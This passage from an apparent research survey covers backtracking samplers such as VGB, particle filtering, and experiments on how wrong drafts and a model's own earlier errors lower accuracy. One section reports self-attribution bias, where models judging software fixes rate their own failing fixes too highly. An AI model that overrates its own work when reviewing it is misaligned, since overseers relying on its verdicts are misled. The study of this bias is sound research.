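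The condition on the scores requires the scorer to give a hopeless partial answer exactly zero, because its true value is zero. If a judge approves a step from which the model can never recover, the theorem no longer applies. If the partial answer still has a small chance of success, the theorem allows the score to be too high, but the bound on the number of steps can rise sharply. For example, if a partial answer has a 1% chance of success and the scorer gives it 50%, the score is 50 times too high and the bound rises by a factor of about six million. The actual number of steps may be much lower, but the guarantee is clearly more useful against many small errors than against one confident false acceptance.

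The exact final reward can be just as hard to obtain. A proof checker can provide one for a formal proof, but a test suite with gaps or a model that grades essays cannot. Without an exact reward, no method can be sure of reaching the exact target mix.

A weaker theorem drops the exact final reward and requires the scores to be accurate only on average. The average is over partial answers drawn from the target mix, and both *V̂*/*V* and *V*/*V̂* must average at most 1 + ε. The guarantee is weaker too. For all but a share δ of the target's answers, VGB produces the answer with at least

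δ/(48*H*(1 + ε)²)

times the probability that the target gives it. With 32 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, an answer could be about 18,600 times rarer than it should be. This rules out missing most good answers altogether, but it says little about their proportions. The required number of steps grows as *H*⁵.

Even this average condition is more than ordinary training provides. Training makes a scorer accurate on the base model's typical answers, but the partial answers that lead to success may be very rare among those. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that such accuracy isn't enough. A small absolute error isn't enough either. Suppose only one string of 40 bits is right, and the scorer gives zero to every partial string of up to 20 bits and is exact after that. None of its scores is off by more than one in a million, but no method could find the right string without an enormous search. Rohatgi and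 colleagues leave open when standard training produces scorers that meet their conditions.

*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the walk to language models that fill in the blanks of a text in varying orders. It again assumes that score errors are bounded and the final reward is exact.

### Keeping several partial answers instead of stepping back

A system can also protect itself by following several paths at once. In particle filtering, it keeps *N* partial answers, extends each by one step, and draws *N* of the results at random, favouring those whose scores rose. It may copy some several times and drop others. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proved that its answers approach the target mix as *N* grows, provided the average scoring error meets a condition. Particle filtering is also faster than VGB if the computer can extend all the partial answers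 at once, because the time then grows as *H* rather than *H*².

For 100 steps with perfect scores, if one step can at most double the value, this guarantee requires two million partial answers to get within 0.1 of the target. The experiments used far fewer, often 32.

Golowich and colleagues also proved that if the scores can be off by a constant factor, any method that never uses later scores to revise an earlier selection must keep more partial answers as *H* increases. No fixed number of partial answers is therefore enough for every length. However, the proven minimum grows extremely slowly, and the formula still gives less than two for a million steps. The result doesn't establish how many partial answers a practical system needs.

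Their results on mathematics problems raise a more basic doubt about the theory. On MATH-500, particle filtering was at least as accurate as choosing the best of 32 independent answers in the great majority of cases. But when they varied the scorer on ten of the problems, scores further from the ideal often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that more extreme scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also lose some kinds of right answer. This would move the output away from the target mix but help a user who needs only one right answer. The theory rates scorers by closeness to that mix, so its ranking can be wrong for such a user.

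### Experiments with VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues first tested whether trained scorers cause the problems in their examples. In the letter task, with answers of five to ten letters, VGB came closer to the correct mix than forward-only sampling, and its advantage grew with answer length. They also built a task in which some values depend on whether a sum of several bits is odd or even. This is hard for neural networks to learn, but the next bit reveals the answer, so a partly trained scorer in effect scores one step late. Except at the earliest stages of training, VGB took less time than forward-only sampling to find right answers. The scores in this task can violate the theorem's conditions, so VGB can also work when those conditions don't hold, if a mistake soon lowers the score.

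A more demanding test used a small language model trained on balanced brackets, such as "[()]". Its training strings contained mostly square brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues then gave it an unusual opening of 16 round brackets and had it write the remaining 16 characters. The table shows results from 3,000 completions with each of five methods, none of which could use the exact final reward. VGB with momentum is a variant of VGB that changes direction less often.

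| Method | Right answers | Distinct right answers | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Forward-only sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each character | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |

VGB turned most of the forward-only sampler's failures into right answers without losing variety. Always choosing the best-scored of eight candidates was slightly more accurate, but it produced only 18 different right answers. Both VGB variants used more steps than forward-only sampling. If a perfect check is available at the end, and someone wants just one right answer to this problem, restarting takes far fewer steps than backtracking. Forward-only sampling with restarts would need about 29 steps for each right answer, compared with more than 400 for plain VGB.

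VGB has a clearer advantage when the mix of answers matters. In another test with 12 unusual openings and the exact final reward, Rohatgi and colleagues compared where the opening brackets appeared in the answers. VGB was closer to the target than forward-only sampling for all 12 openings. The momentum variant was much faster but lost this advantage.

They also found that, for one opening, the forward-only sampler most often made its first mistake at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 positions, and the average score fell quickly afterwards. A system that could backtrack would therefore have had a reason to do so long before the end.

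In a more realistic task, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, wrote test cases of up to 32 tokens for a Python function that adds an item to a list. Both methods had the exact final reward, so the comparison concerned only the mix of valid tests. VGB matched the correct distribution of list lengths clearly better, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2 for forward-only sampling. The share of distinct tests was almost the same, at 37.4% and 37.0%. Forward-only sampling matched the types of object in the lists slightly better, but the difference was smaller than the standard error.

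The benefit in this task also depended on which of the model's internal states the scorer used. VGB was more accurate than forward-only sampling when the scorer used an average of the states over all the tokens written so far, but not when it used only the state at the latest token. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that the latest state may mostly reflect recent text. If the scores no longer reflect an old mistake, they won't lead VGB to go back to it.

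The same small model also had to write a sentence without the letter "e". The scorer checked only whether an "e" had appeared so far. One forward-only answer included the word "hamburgars". The model had presumably written "hamburg" first, which passed the check, and then could not finish "hamburgers" without using an "e". GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, generally rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those from forward-only sampling.

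### How far back to erase

VGB deletes one step at a time, but it can do so repeatedly. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) studies whether a system ever needs to return to a much earlier point. It starts with a task of *n* steps in which each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of success and otherwise leads to a dead end. With 20 steps, a system that can undo a failed step needs about 40 attempts. A system that starts from scratch after every failure completes the task in only about one in a million runs.

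They then proved that if a system knows exactly how much work remains from each point, undoing the latest step is always enough. The best strategy is to keep the most promising partial answer and try extensions of it until one is better. On the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, a version of this method that used a model's estimates solved 81% of the puzzles in the better of two runs. Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method, solved 74% and used more tokens.

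The proof requires exact knowledge. Azarmehr and colleagues show that small errors in the estimates can make efficient search impossible if they fall in the worst places. If the errors are random and independent, the system can score the same point repeatedly and average them out. The theorem for VGB tolerates any error up to a fixed factor, but its scores measure the chance of finishing rather than the remaining work. In the task with even chances, each successful step doubles the chance of finishing, so a 10% error cannot mask the change. The same step reduces the remaining work by only two attempts, so if a thousand attempts remained, a 1% error, or ten attempts, would mask it.

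Botta and colleagues found that erasing a single token barely helps once a model has reached a difficult point. They trained another small model on balanced brackets and collected 441 unusual prompts on which it made a mistake. They cut each string just before the first wrong bracket, so that everything left could still lead to a right answer, and let the model continue. It finished correctly 33.1% of the time. Erasing the last few tokens first gave these results:

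| Tokens erased | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

The model had reached a viable prefix from which it usually failed, and it tended to fail again after backtracking by one token. A judge that checks only whether a correct ending is still possible would have approved all of these strings. A value score measures the model's chance of success, so it could have detected the problem earlier.

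The improvement may be smaller than it appears in the table. The prompts were 25 to 31 brackets long and complete strings had 32, so erasing eight tokens must also have removed part of the original prompt. Some of the gain may come from replacing unusual text with text the model could continue more easily. Botta and colleagues also used known mistakes to choose where to erase, whereas a working system would have to detect the mistakes itself.

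They then trained a simple judge to detect them. Whenever the judge rejected the text so far, the system erased a few tokens, rewrote them with the model's most probable choices, and continued. On the same difficult strings, up to four erasures of six tokens each raised accuracy to 92.1%. On 10,000 new prompts, up to four erasures of four tokens each reduced errors from 462 to 200. When the model already avoided its least likely tokens, the reduction was smaller, from 240 to 179. In all 225 remaining mistakes they analyzed, the system had used up its erasures.

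More erasing does not always help. Botta and colleagues had the seven-billion-parameter CodeLlama write 800 Python tests and measured the share that were both correct and distinct. The share was 66.0% without backtracking and 71.4% with up to four erasures of four tokens each. Allowing ten erasures gave 69.2%, and erasing ten tokens at a time gave 62.2%, which was worse than no backtracking. With a perfect judge in place of the trained one, the share was still only 71.9%. They suspect that CodeLlama itself was by then the limiting factor, since every rewritten passage is another opportunity for a mistake. Revision in a refinement loop has the same drawback.

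### Erasing text and undoing actions

All these methods assume that deleting a step restores the earlier situation exactly. This is true of text, where removing the last token gives back the previous partial answer. But an agent's steps often change something outside the text. If an agent overwrites a customer table and the system then deletes that step from the context, the table stays overwritten. The value of the shorter text also changes, because the agent would now continue with the overwritten table. Scaffolds that save snapshots can restore files, but they cannot recall an email or reverse a payment.

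Backtracking can also take much longer for an agent. A small model that generates one bracket per step can quickly move back and forth hundreds of times, but one step for an agent may be a test run that takes several minutes. For a task of 100 steps, *H*² is 10,000. None of the experiments with VGB or with erased tokens involved an agent, and the largest model in them had seven billion parameters. The experiments show that backtracking can repair short texts when the scorer detects a mistake soon after the model makes it. If an agent has written a wrong count into its files, notes and tests, the scorer may not detect it, because later checks will be consistent with the mistake.

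## Experiments that put a wrong draft in front of a model

When a model revises a wrong draft and gets the problem wrong again, the problem may be too hard for it, or the draft's mistake may have influenced its answer. Cheng and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by giving 11 models wrong drafts for problems from 8 sets. They call the influence of a failed draft "contextual drag".

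### Accuracy with and without a wrong draft

Cheng and colleagues first had open-weight models solve each set of problems from scratch. They used the wrong answers of the three best models as drafts, so that the drafts would be plausible. They kept only problems on which these models had given at least two right and two wrong answers, which left 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and 653 of 1,362 puzzles in the Game of 24. A second attempt at such problems has a real chance of success, so a refinement loop ought to be useful.

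Each model then attempted every problem 16 times with no draft in the prompt and 16 times with one or two wrong drafts. The instructions were to check each draft step by step, give a verdict, and then write a solution, which could reuse sound ideas from the draft. All 11 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

The table shows some of the results. HMMT is another American mathematics competition, and MMLU-Redux is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

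| Model and task | Clean slate | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Nemotron-32B, AIME 2024 | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2024 | 98.75% | 98.75% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5, HMMT 2025 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2024 | 21.9% | 22.3% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Redux | 70.6% | 40.5% | 22.0% |

Most of the open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points on the mathematics problems. The AIME figures are rough because they come from only ten problems, but the losses on the 569 MMLU-Redux questions were even larger. Qwen3-8B was one of the few exceptions. Its drafts on HMMT 2024 came from stronger models, so even a wrong draft may have contained steps that Qwen3-8B would not have found.

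The commercial models lost much less. However, Cheng and colleagues chose problems that were hard for open-weight models, and Gemini 3 Pro could solve nearly all of them, so the result doesn't show that Gemini would resist a wrong draft on a problem it finds hard. They also tested the commercial models only on competition mathematics because of the cost.

Extra attempts did not make up for a wrong draft. GPT-OSS-20B solved 83% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in five attempts when the prompt contained no draft, but only 40% when it contained one wrong draft.

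The instruction to check the draft caused some of GPT-OSS-20B's loss on AIME 2024. When Cheng and colleagues removed it, the model's accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 41.3%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss shown in the table. But removing the instruction lowered Nemotron-32B's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 49.4% to 39.4%. Neither model reached its clean-slate accuracy with either prompt.

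### How the new answers resemble the draft

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, the four-number puzzle, to see what the models take from a draft. Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation at each fork. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of nodes one must add, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other.

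Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the wrong draft is 6 × 4 + (3 − 2), which makes 25. The solution 6 × 4 × (3 − 2) is one edit away, since only the plus sign changes. The solution (6 ÷ 2 + 3) × 4 is also right, but it is further from the draft because its tree has a different shape.

Cheng and colleagues measured how far each wrong draft was from the answers the model gave from scratch and from those it gave after reading the draft. The answers given after reading the draft were clearly closer to it. This held even when the researchers deleted the sentence that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas, so the models were not just following that instruction. As the example shows, a model can stay close to a wrong draft and still reach the right answer. But accuracy on the puzzles also fell sharply, from 76.3% to 32.9% for Qwen3-8B with one draft, so the models were often keeping the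 wrong parts.

### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

Cheng and colleagues tested whether contextual drag is only a failure to notice mistakes, in which case a reliable warning should remove it. They stated several times in the prompt, in capital letters, that the draft's final answer was incorrect and that the model must not copy it.

On AIME 2024, the warning raised Nemotron-32B's accuracy from 67.5% to 76.9%, still below its clean-slate accuracy of 83.8%. GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5% with the warning, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 43.8% to 25.0%.

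Several models beat their clean-slate accuracy on MMLU-Redux, where Nemotron-32B rose from 67.2% to 80.3%. A draft marked as wrong makes a multiple-choice question easier because it rules out one of the options. But all six models in this test stayed below their clean-slate accuracy on GPQA, which is also multiple-choice.

Cheng and colleagues also looked at runs in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these runs, Nemotron-7B scored 83.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 67.8% when it started without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.9% without a draft. This selection favours the models, because a model is more likely to find the mistake in a problem it understands. Nemotron's gain may therefore owe little to the draft. GPT-OSS-20B's loss is harder to attribute to the selection, which should have raised its score.

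Even after a judge correctly rejects a draft, the draft can still lead a model like GPT-OSS-20B into errors if it stays in the context. Cheng and colleagues ran this model in a simple refinement loop, in which each answer, right or wrong, became the draft for the next round. Average accuracy over 16 such loops gradually declined, while a majority vote over independent answers became steadily more accurate as the number of answers grew.

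### Cleaning the draft or training the model to start again

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up a draft before the model used it. In the first, the model revised the draft and then solved the problem with the revised version in the prompt. In the second, a three-stage filter, the model wrote a general strategy from the problem alone, picked out the steps of the draft that were correct and fitted the strategy, and then solved the problem with only those steps in the prompt.

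Neither method's final stage included an instruction to check the draft, so the fair comparison is with an unchanged wrong draft and no such instruction. CRUXEval-I, in the last row, tests reasoning about short Python programs.

| Model and task | Clean slate | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 42.3% | 62.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 47.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
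| Nemotron-32B, HMMT 2025 | 80.4% | 67.6% | 74.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, CRUXEval-I | 75.8% | 54.0% | 65.4% | 62.9% |

Filtering was more reliable overall, probably because the strategy came from a stage in which the model had not seen the draft. Both methods depend on the model's own judgement of what is correct. They also at least double the computation, and in most of these cases a clean-slate attempt was more accurate.

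For the other remedy, training, Cheng and colleagues built 80,000 examples for GPT-OSS-20B, half with a right draft and half with a wrong one. The examples showed the model confirming a right draft and reusing its answer, or finding the error in a wrong draft and then solving the problem as if from scratch. They spliced the error-finding and the solution together from separate runs, so the solution never referred to the draft.

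This fallback training raised accuracy after a wrong draft but lowered it after a right one. The last column, calculated from the reported figures, gives the share of drafts that would have to be wrong for the training to raise overall accuracy.

| Competition | Wrong draft, before and after training | Right draft, before and after training | Break-even share of wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5% → 40.6% | 73.1% → 50.6% | 49% |
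| AIME 2025 | 18.8% → 20.7% | 73.6% → 49.0% | 93% |
| HMMT 2024 | 13.3% → 19.2% | 70.3% → 44.9% | 81% |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.2% → 27.8% | 76.8% → 49.1% | 81% |

After training, the model was about as accurate with a correct draft as the original model was with no draft, so it had lost most of the benefit of correct drafts. That is a poor trade in a system with a judge, where most approved drafts should be correct. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers gave smaller gains after wrong drafts, between 1.9 and 5.0 points.

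### Bad openings

When a model writes an answer step by step, its own first steps can act like a wrong draft. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues described in the first section, openings from wrong answers lowered accuracy by up to 27.5 points, and adding "wait" and "however" recovered at most 9.2 points. The problems came from AIME 2024 and GPQA, and the models wrote eight continuations of each opening.

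Openings from right answers raised accuracy by up to 20.2 points. Some of the bad openings contained no outright error. One, for example, converted units unnecessarily, which made the rest of the calculation more complicated. In the theory of step-by-step generation, such an opening is a viable prefix with a low value. Openings had a strong effect when they made up 15% of the answer, and the effect levelled off at about 35%.

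Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, tested inserting words like "wait" into Qwen3-4B's failed solutions to AIME 2026 problems. They cut each solution at ten evenly spaced points and generated 16 continuations from each cut. In the solutions they present, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. Adding "wait" or "hmm" at the cut worked about as well as adding "turtle", "banana" or nothing. When the researchers sent the same text as a new message from the user, many more continuations were right. They suggest that a model treats a few words inserted into a long chain of its own reasoning as part of that reasoning, but treats a user's message as an outside instruction.

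They built a correction method on this result. A small trained network picks where to cut a suspect solution, and the system then sends the message "Resolve this concisely." Average accuracy over four models and six sets of problems rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. Part of this gain may come from more solutions finishing within the token limit. Qwen3-8B scored only 35.8% on AIME 2024 before correction, while Cheng and colleagues measured 75.0% for the same model with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Many of the failed solutions had therefore probably run out of tokens, and asking the model to be concise would help with these even if the reasoning contained no mistake.

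*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that inserting statements of uncertainty, written as percentages, into a model's own text measurably steered four small open-weight models away from wrong paths. But the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the researchers showed them where the error was. This fits the estimate in *Detection Is Not Enough* that few failed solutions contain much worth keeping.

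An opening from a wrong answer may differ from a good one in many ways, so it is hard to say which part of it misleads the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a more precise test. The researchers corrupted one step in a correct chain of reasoning, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. Continuations that reached a wrong answer reused more of the corrupted material than those that recovered from the error. The planted error therefore fed into the later steps, and the model was not just failing by chance.

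### Errors in a long history

After a hundred steps, an agent may have a hundred earlier results in its context, some of them wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each word a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

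The researchers wrote false histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model correctly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect when the history contained no errors, so its length alone was not a problem for them. But they too became less accurate when it contained mistakes. The researchers' explanation is that models learn in training to produce a likely continuation of their context, and another error is a likely continuation of a history full of errors.

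Under self-conditioning, the wrong count in the customer example would also make the model more likely to get the division wrong.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for how such errors could build up. The chance of failure at a step is its chance with a clean history plus a constant *c* times the sum of the failure chances at all earlier steps. If the chance with a clean history is always *q*, the chance at step *t* is about

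*q*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹

With *q* = 1% and *c* = 0.02, the chance of failure is 1% at the first step and about 7% at the hundredth. These values are invented, and the researchers did not fit the formula to data. The example shows only that a small effect of each error can become large over a long run.

Agents can also repeat an action that has just failed. In tests with small models, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely each possible next action was before and after a failed tool call. The wrong call was never the most likely action before the failure, but in a large share of cases it was afterwards. The correct call also became more likely, because it usually differs from the failed one by a single argument, but by less.

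Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the addition task. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or all wrong. Models from the same family lost a lot of accuracy in the experiments on contextual drag, but the tasks differed. Sinha and colleagues found that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues put a draft in the prompt and asked the models to consider it. An agent usually has to consider its earlier output, as in the second task, because it needs those results. If reasoning protects a model by letting it ignore what it wrote before, it won't help an agent that has to divide by a saved count.

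Other remedies had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck the running total in every turn. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled the context and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. This is possible in this task because the model needs only the latest total from the past. If that total is wrong, however, a shorter history will not correct it.

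Sinha and colleagues also read annotated logs of failed runs from three sets of agent tasks. They estimate that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They looked for notes about repeated mistakes or plans distorted by earlier errors, so the percentages are rough and don't establish the cause.

### Whether the mistake itself does the harm

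A draft also makes the prompt longer and may change how much work the model does. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, found signs of this with a small Qwen3 model and 60 competition problems. The model was right 15.5% of the time with four wrong solutions in the prompt, compared with 27.7% when it started without any. But solutions to unrelated problems, matched for length, lowered accuracy by a similar amount. The model also wrote only about 1,700 tokens on average when given the wrong solutions, compared with 8,300 without them. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the model reasoning less, whatever the drafts contain.

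The content also had some influence. When Farmanfarmaian swapped the final answer shown with one of the solutions for a different wrong answer, the model became 6.8 points more likely to give the new answer. Hiding the final answers did not improve accuracy, but those answers could still appear earlier in the solutions.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found stronger evidence that models do worse when they see their own mistakes. Small coding models got up to eight retries after writing a program that failed. When they saw the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. The smallest Qwen model eventually solved 68.8% of the tasks with its failed program in view and 74.9% without it. Adding correct programs for other tasks to the prompt made no measurable difference, so extra text alone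 cannot explain the lower success rate.

The two results on unrelated material may differ because the researchers presented it differently. Verma gave the models solved examples of other tasks, while Farmanfarmaian presented unrelated solutions as candidates for the problem being solved, which could easily mislead a model. Correction rates can also depend on who appears to have written the mistake. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), models corrected 8.5% of their wrong answers when the reasoning appeared as their own and 15.7% when it appeared as someone else's.

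In Verma's study, the penalty for seeing a failed program shrank as the models became more accurate, from 13.8 points for the weakest of six configurations to 1.9 for the strongest. Qwen models of every size tested stuck to their old programs about equally, so the stronger models were no better at departing from a draft. Verma's explanation for the smaller penalty is that the stronger models' failed programs were closer to being right.

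### Newer commercial models

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They inserted a wrong solution either as the user's suggestion or as the model's earlier reply, and nobody in the conversation pointed out the mistake. Performance fell by 38% on problems about geometric shapes and by 40% on programming problems. In smaller open-weight models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once increased the drop in performance by more than 14%.

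These losses are much larger than those Cheng and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost at most 7.5 points on competition mathematics. Nam and colleagues limited Gemini's reasoning to 2,048 tokens and did not ask it to check the suggested answer. The tasks also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison why the losses were larger, but it shows that a model that looks robust in one test can be easily misled in another.

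Nam and colleagues also trained small models on conversations that contained invented mistakes. When the context was misleading, these models did 43% to 60% better than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Neither group tested the next generation of models. *ContextEcho* (2026) includes three of them in a related test of how much a long coding session changes a model's manner of speaking. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, GPT-6 hardly at all, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. A change of manner is not a reasoning error, so these results can't be used to predict how the models would handle a wrong draft, but they suggest that newer models still differ widely in how strongly a long context affects them.

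### From planted drafts to approved ones

These experiments isolate the effect of a wrong draft, but in a working system the judge determines how often a model sees one. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was 73.1% with a right draft, 17.5% with a wrong one and 51.9% with no draft. Keeping a draft in the context would therefore lower its average accuracy only if more than 38% of the drafts were wrong.

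If half the drafts are wrong and there is no judge, average accuracy is about 45%, which is worse than starting without a draft. With the MATH-500 judge from the first section, 29% of the approved drafts would be wrong, and average accuracy after an approved draft would be about 57%. The judge makes the drafts useful overall, but when it approves a wrong draft, the model still has only a 17.5% chance of recovering.

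The real figure could be lower. This judge's error rates come from a different set of problems, and plausible mistakes by strong models are probably harder to catch than average ones. Cheng and colleagues also asked the models to check the drafts and did not tell them that a judge had approved one, whereas an agent that reads "customer count checked" in its notes has less reason to look for a mistake.

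A judge's earlier verdict can affect a later judge as well. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 classified 76.3% of cases correctly on its own and 68.5% when each case came with a wrong label from an earlier evaluation. With a warning added to the prompt, the estimated drop in accuracy was zero, with a margin of error of about five points in either direction. A second judge may therefore catch fewer mistakes if it sees the first judge's approval than if it sees only the work.

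## Experiments on how models treat their own earlier answers

Cheng and colleagues put wrong drafts into the prompt, most of them from other models. In a refinement loop or an agent run, the earlier work is usually the model's own. If a model is slower to abandon a claim because it made the claim itself, it may approve a mistake it would have caught in someone else's work.

### Identical errors in two places

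In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same wrong answers either in the user's message, along with the question, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. When a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, for example, one model explained that the answer is 2. When its own reply began with the same words, the model ended the reply without correcting the error.

The problems had three levels of complexity: 286 one-step questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an error that GPT-4.1 had inserted into the solution, and 448 harder mathematics problems with mistakes that language models had actually made. The table shows average accuracy for 14 open-weight models, none of which reasoned at length before answering.

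| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two columns the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

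The blind spot averaged 64.5%. This figure is the relative loss of accuracy, not the share of errors the models missed. On the school problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in the reply, which is a blind spot of 97%. The models also differed widely. On the one-step questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own replies, and Qwen3-14B recovered from 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two closed models in a separate test, had an average blind spot of 41.4%.

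The two conditions differ in more than authorship. After a user's message, the model has to write something, but after "The answer is 3" in its own reply, it can stop. Some of the blind spot may therefore be a failure to keep writing. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these factors and limits the conclusion to conversational role (whether text appears in the user's turn or the model's).

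Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" helped less. Jeon and colleagues, by contrast, found that "wait" worked no better than "turtle". The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference. Tsui's models could usually correct the error when a user presented it, while Jeon and colleagues used competition problems that their model had already failed.

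Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models made naturally and showed each model its own errors as if a user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, and some of those corrections may have come from having another attempt. So a model can't easily fix most of the errors it makes and leaves in place, whether they appear as its own or as a user's. The 64.5% figure is for planted errors and would greatly overstate how much attributing errors to a user can help in a working loop.

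Tsui counted final answers, which doesn't separate noticing an error from fixing it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* measured the two separately and found little connection between them. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model can correct an error without detecting it by solving the problem again and getting the right answer.

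### The explanation from training data

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. These examples mostly show polished answers. In five common collections, the median example contains no word such as "wait" or "hmm" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median examples contain 30 and 170 such words. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own reply.

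To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the school problems, accuracy after an error in the model's reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Accuracy after an error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also shrinks the blind spot because the measure is a ratio. The training clearly taught the model to recover from its own errors, but the 76.0% figure somewhat overstates the gain.

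Tsui also changed the internal states of two small models directly. The direction of the change was the average difference between a model's state after an error in its own reply and its state after the same error in a user's message. Pushing Llama's state in this direction, towards its state for user text, raised accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to 31.4%. A push of the same size in a random direction raised it only to 2.8%. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the state in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

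### Rating finished work

A judge is asked for a verdict, so it does not have to interrupt itself to give one. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for real software faults and rate how likely each fix was to be correct. The models rated a fix higher when it appeared in their own part of the conversation than when it appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. The increase was largest for fixes that failed the software's tests, so the ratings became worse at separating good fixes from bad ones.

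Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect by itself. The bias depended on where the work appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had just written the code. A developer who tests a judge on stored examples from other authors may therefore underestimate how often it will approve its own mistakes. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

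*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested the reverse change by presenting a model's own claim as someone else's. This improved correction more than telling the model to distrust itself or repeating the claim within its reasoning. The experiment had only 30 trials per setting, and the researchers already knew which claim was wrong. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing work in a fresh session for similar reasons but does not measure the blind spot itself.

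### Attachment to an answer and overreaction to advice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied what happens when a model sees its first answer again and another model disagrees with it. A model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second message showed either that choice or "xx" in its place, along with advice from another model that agreed, disagreed or was blank. The message also gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The first model then chose again.

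The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions.

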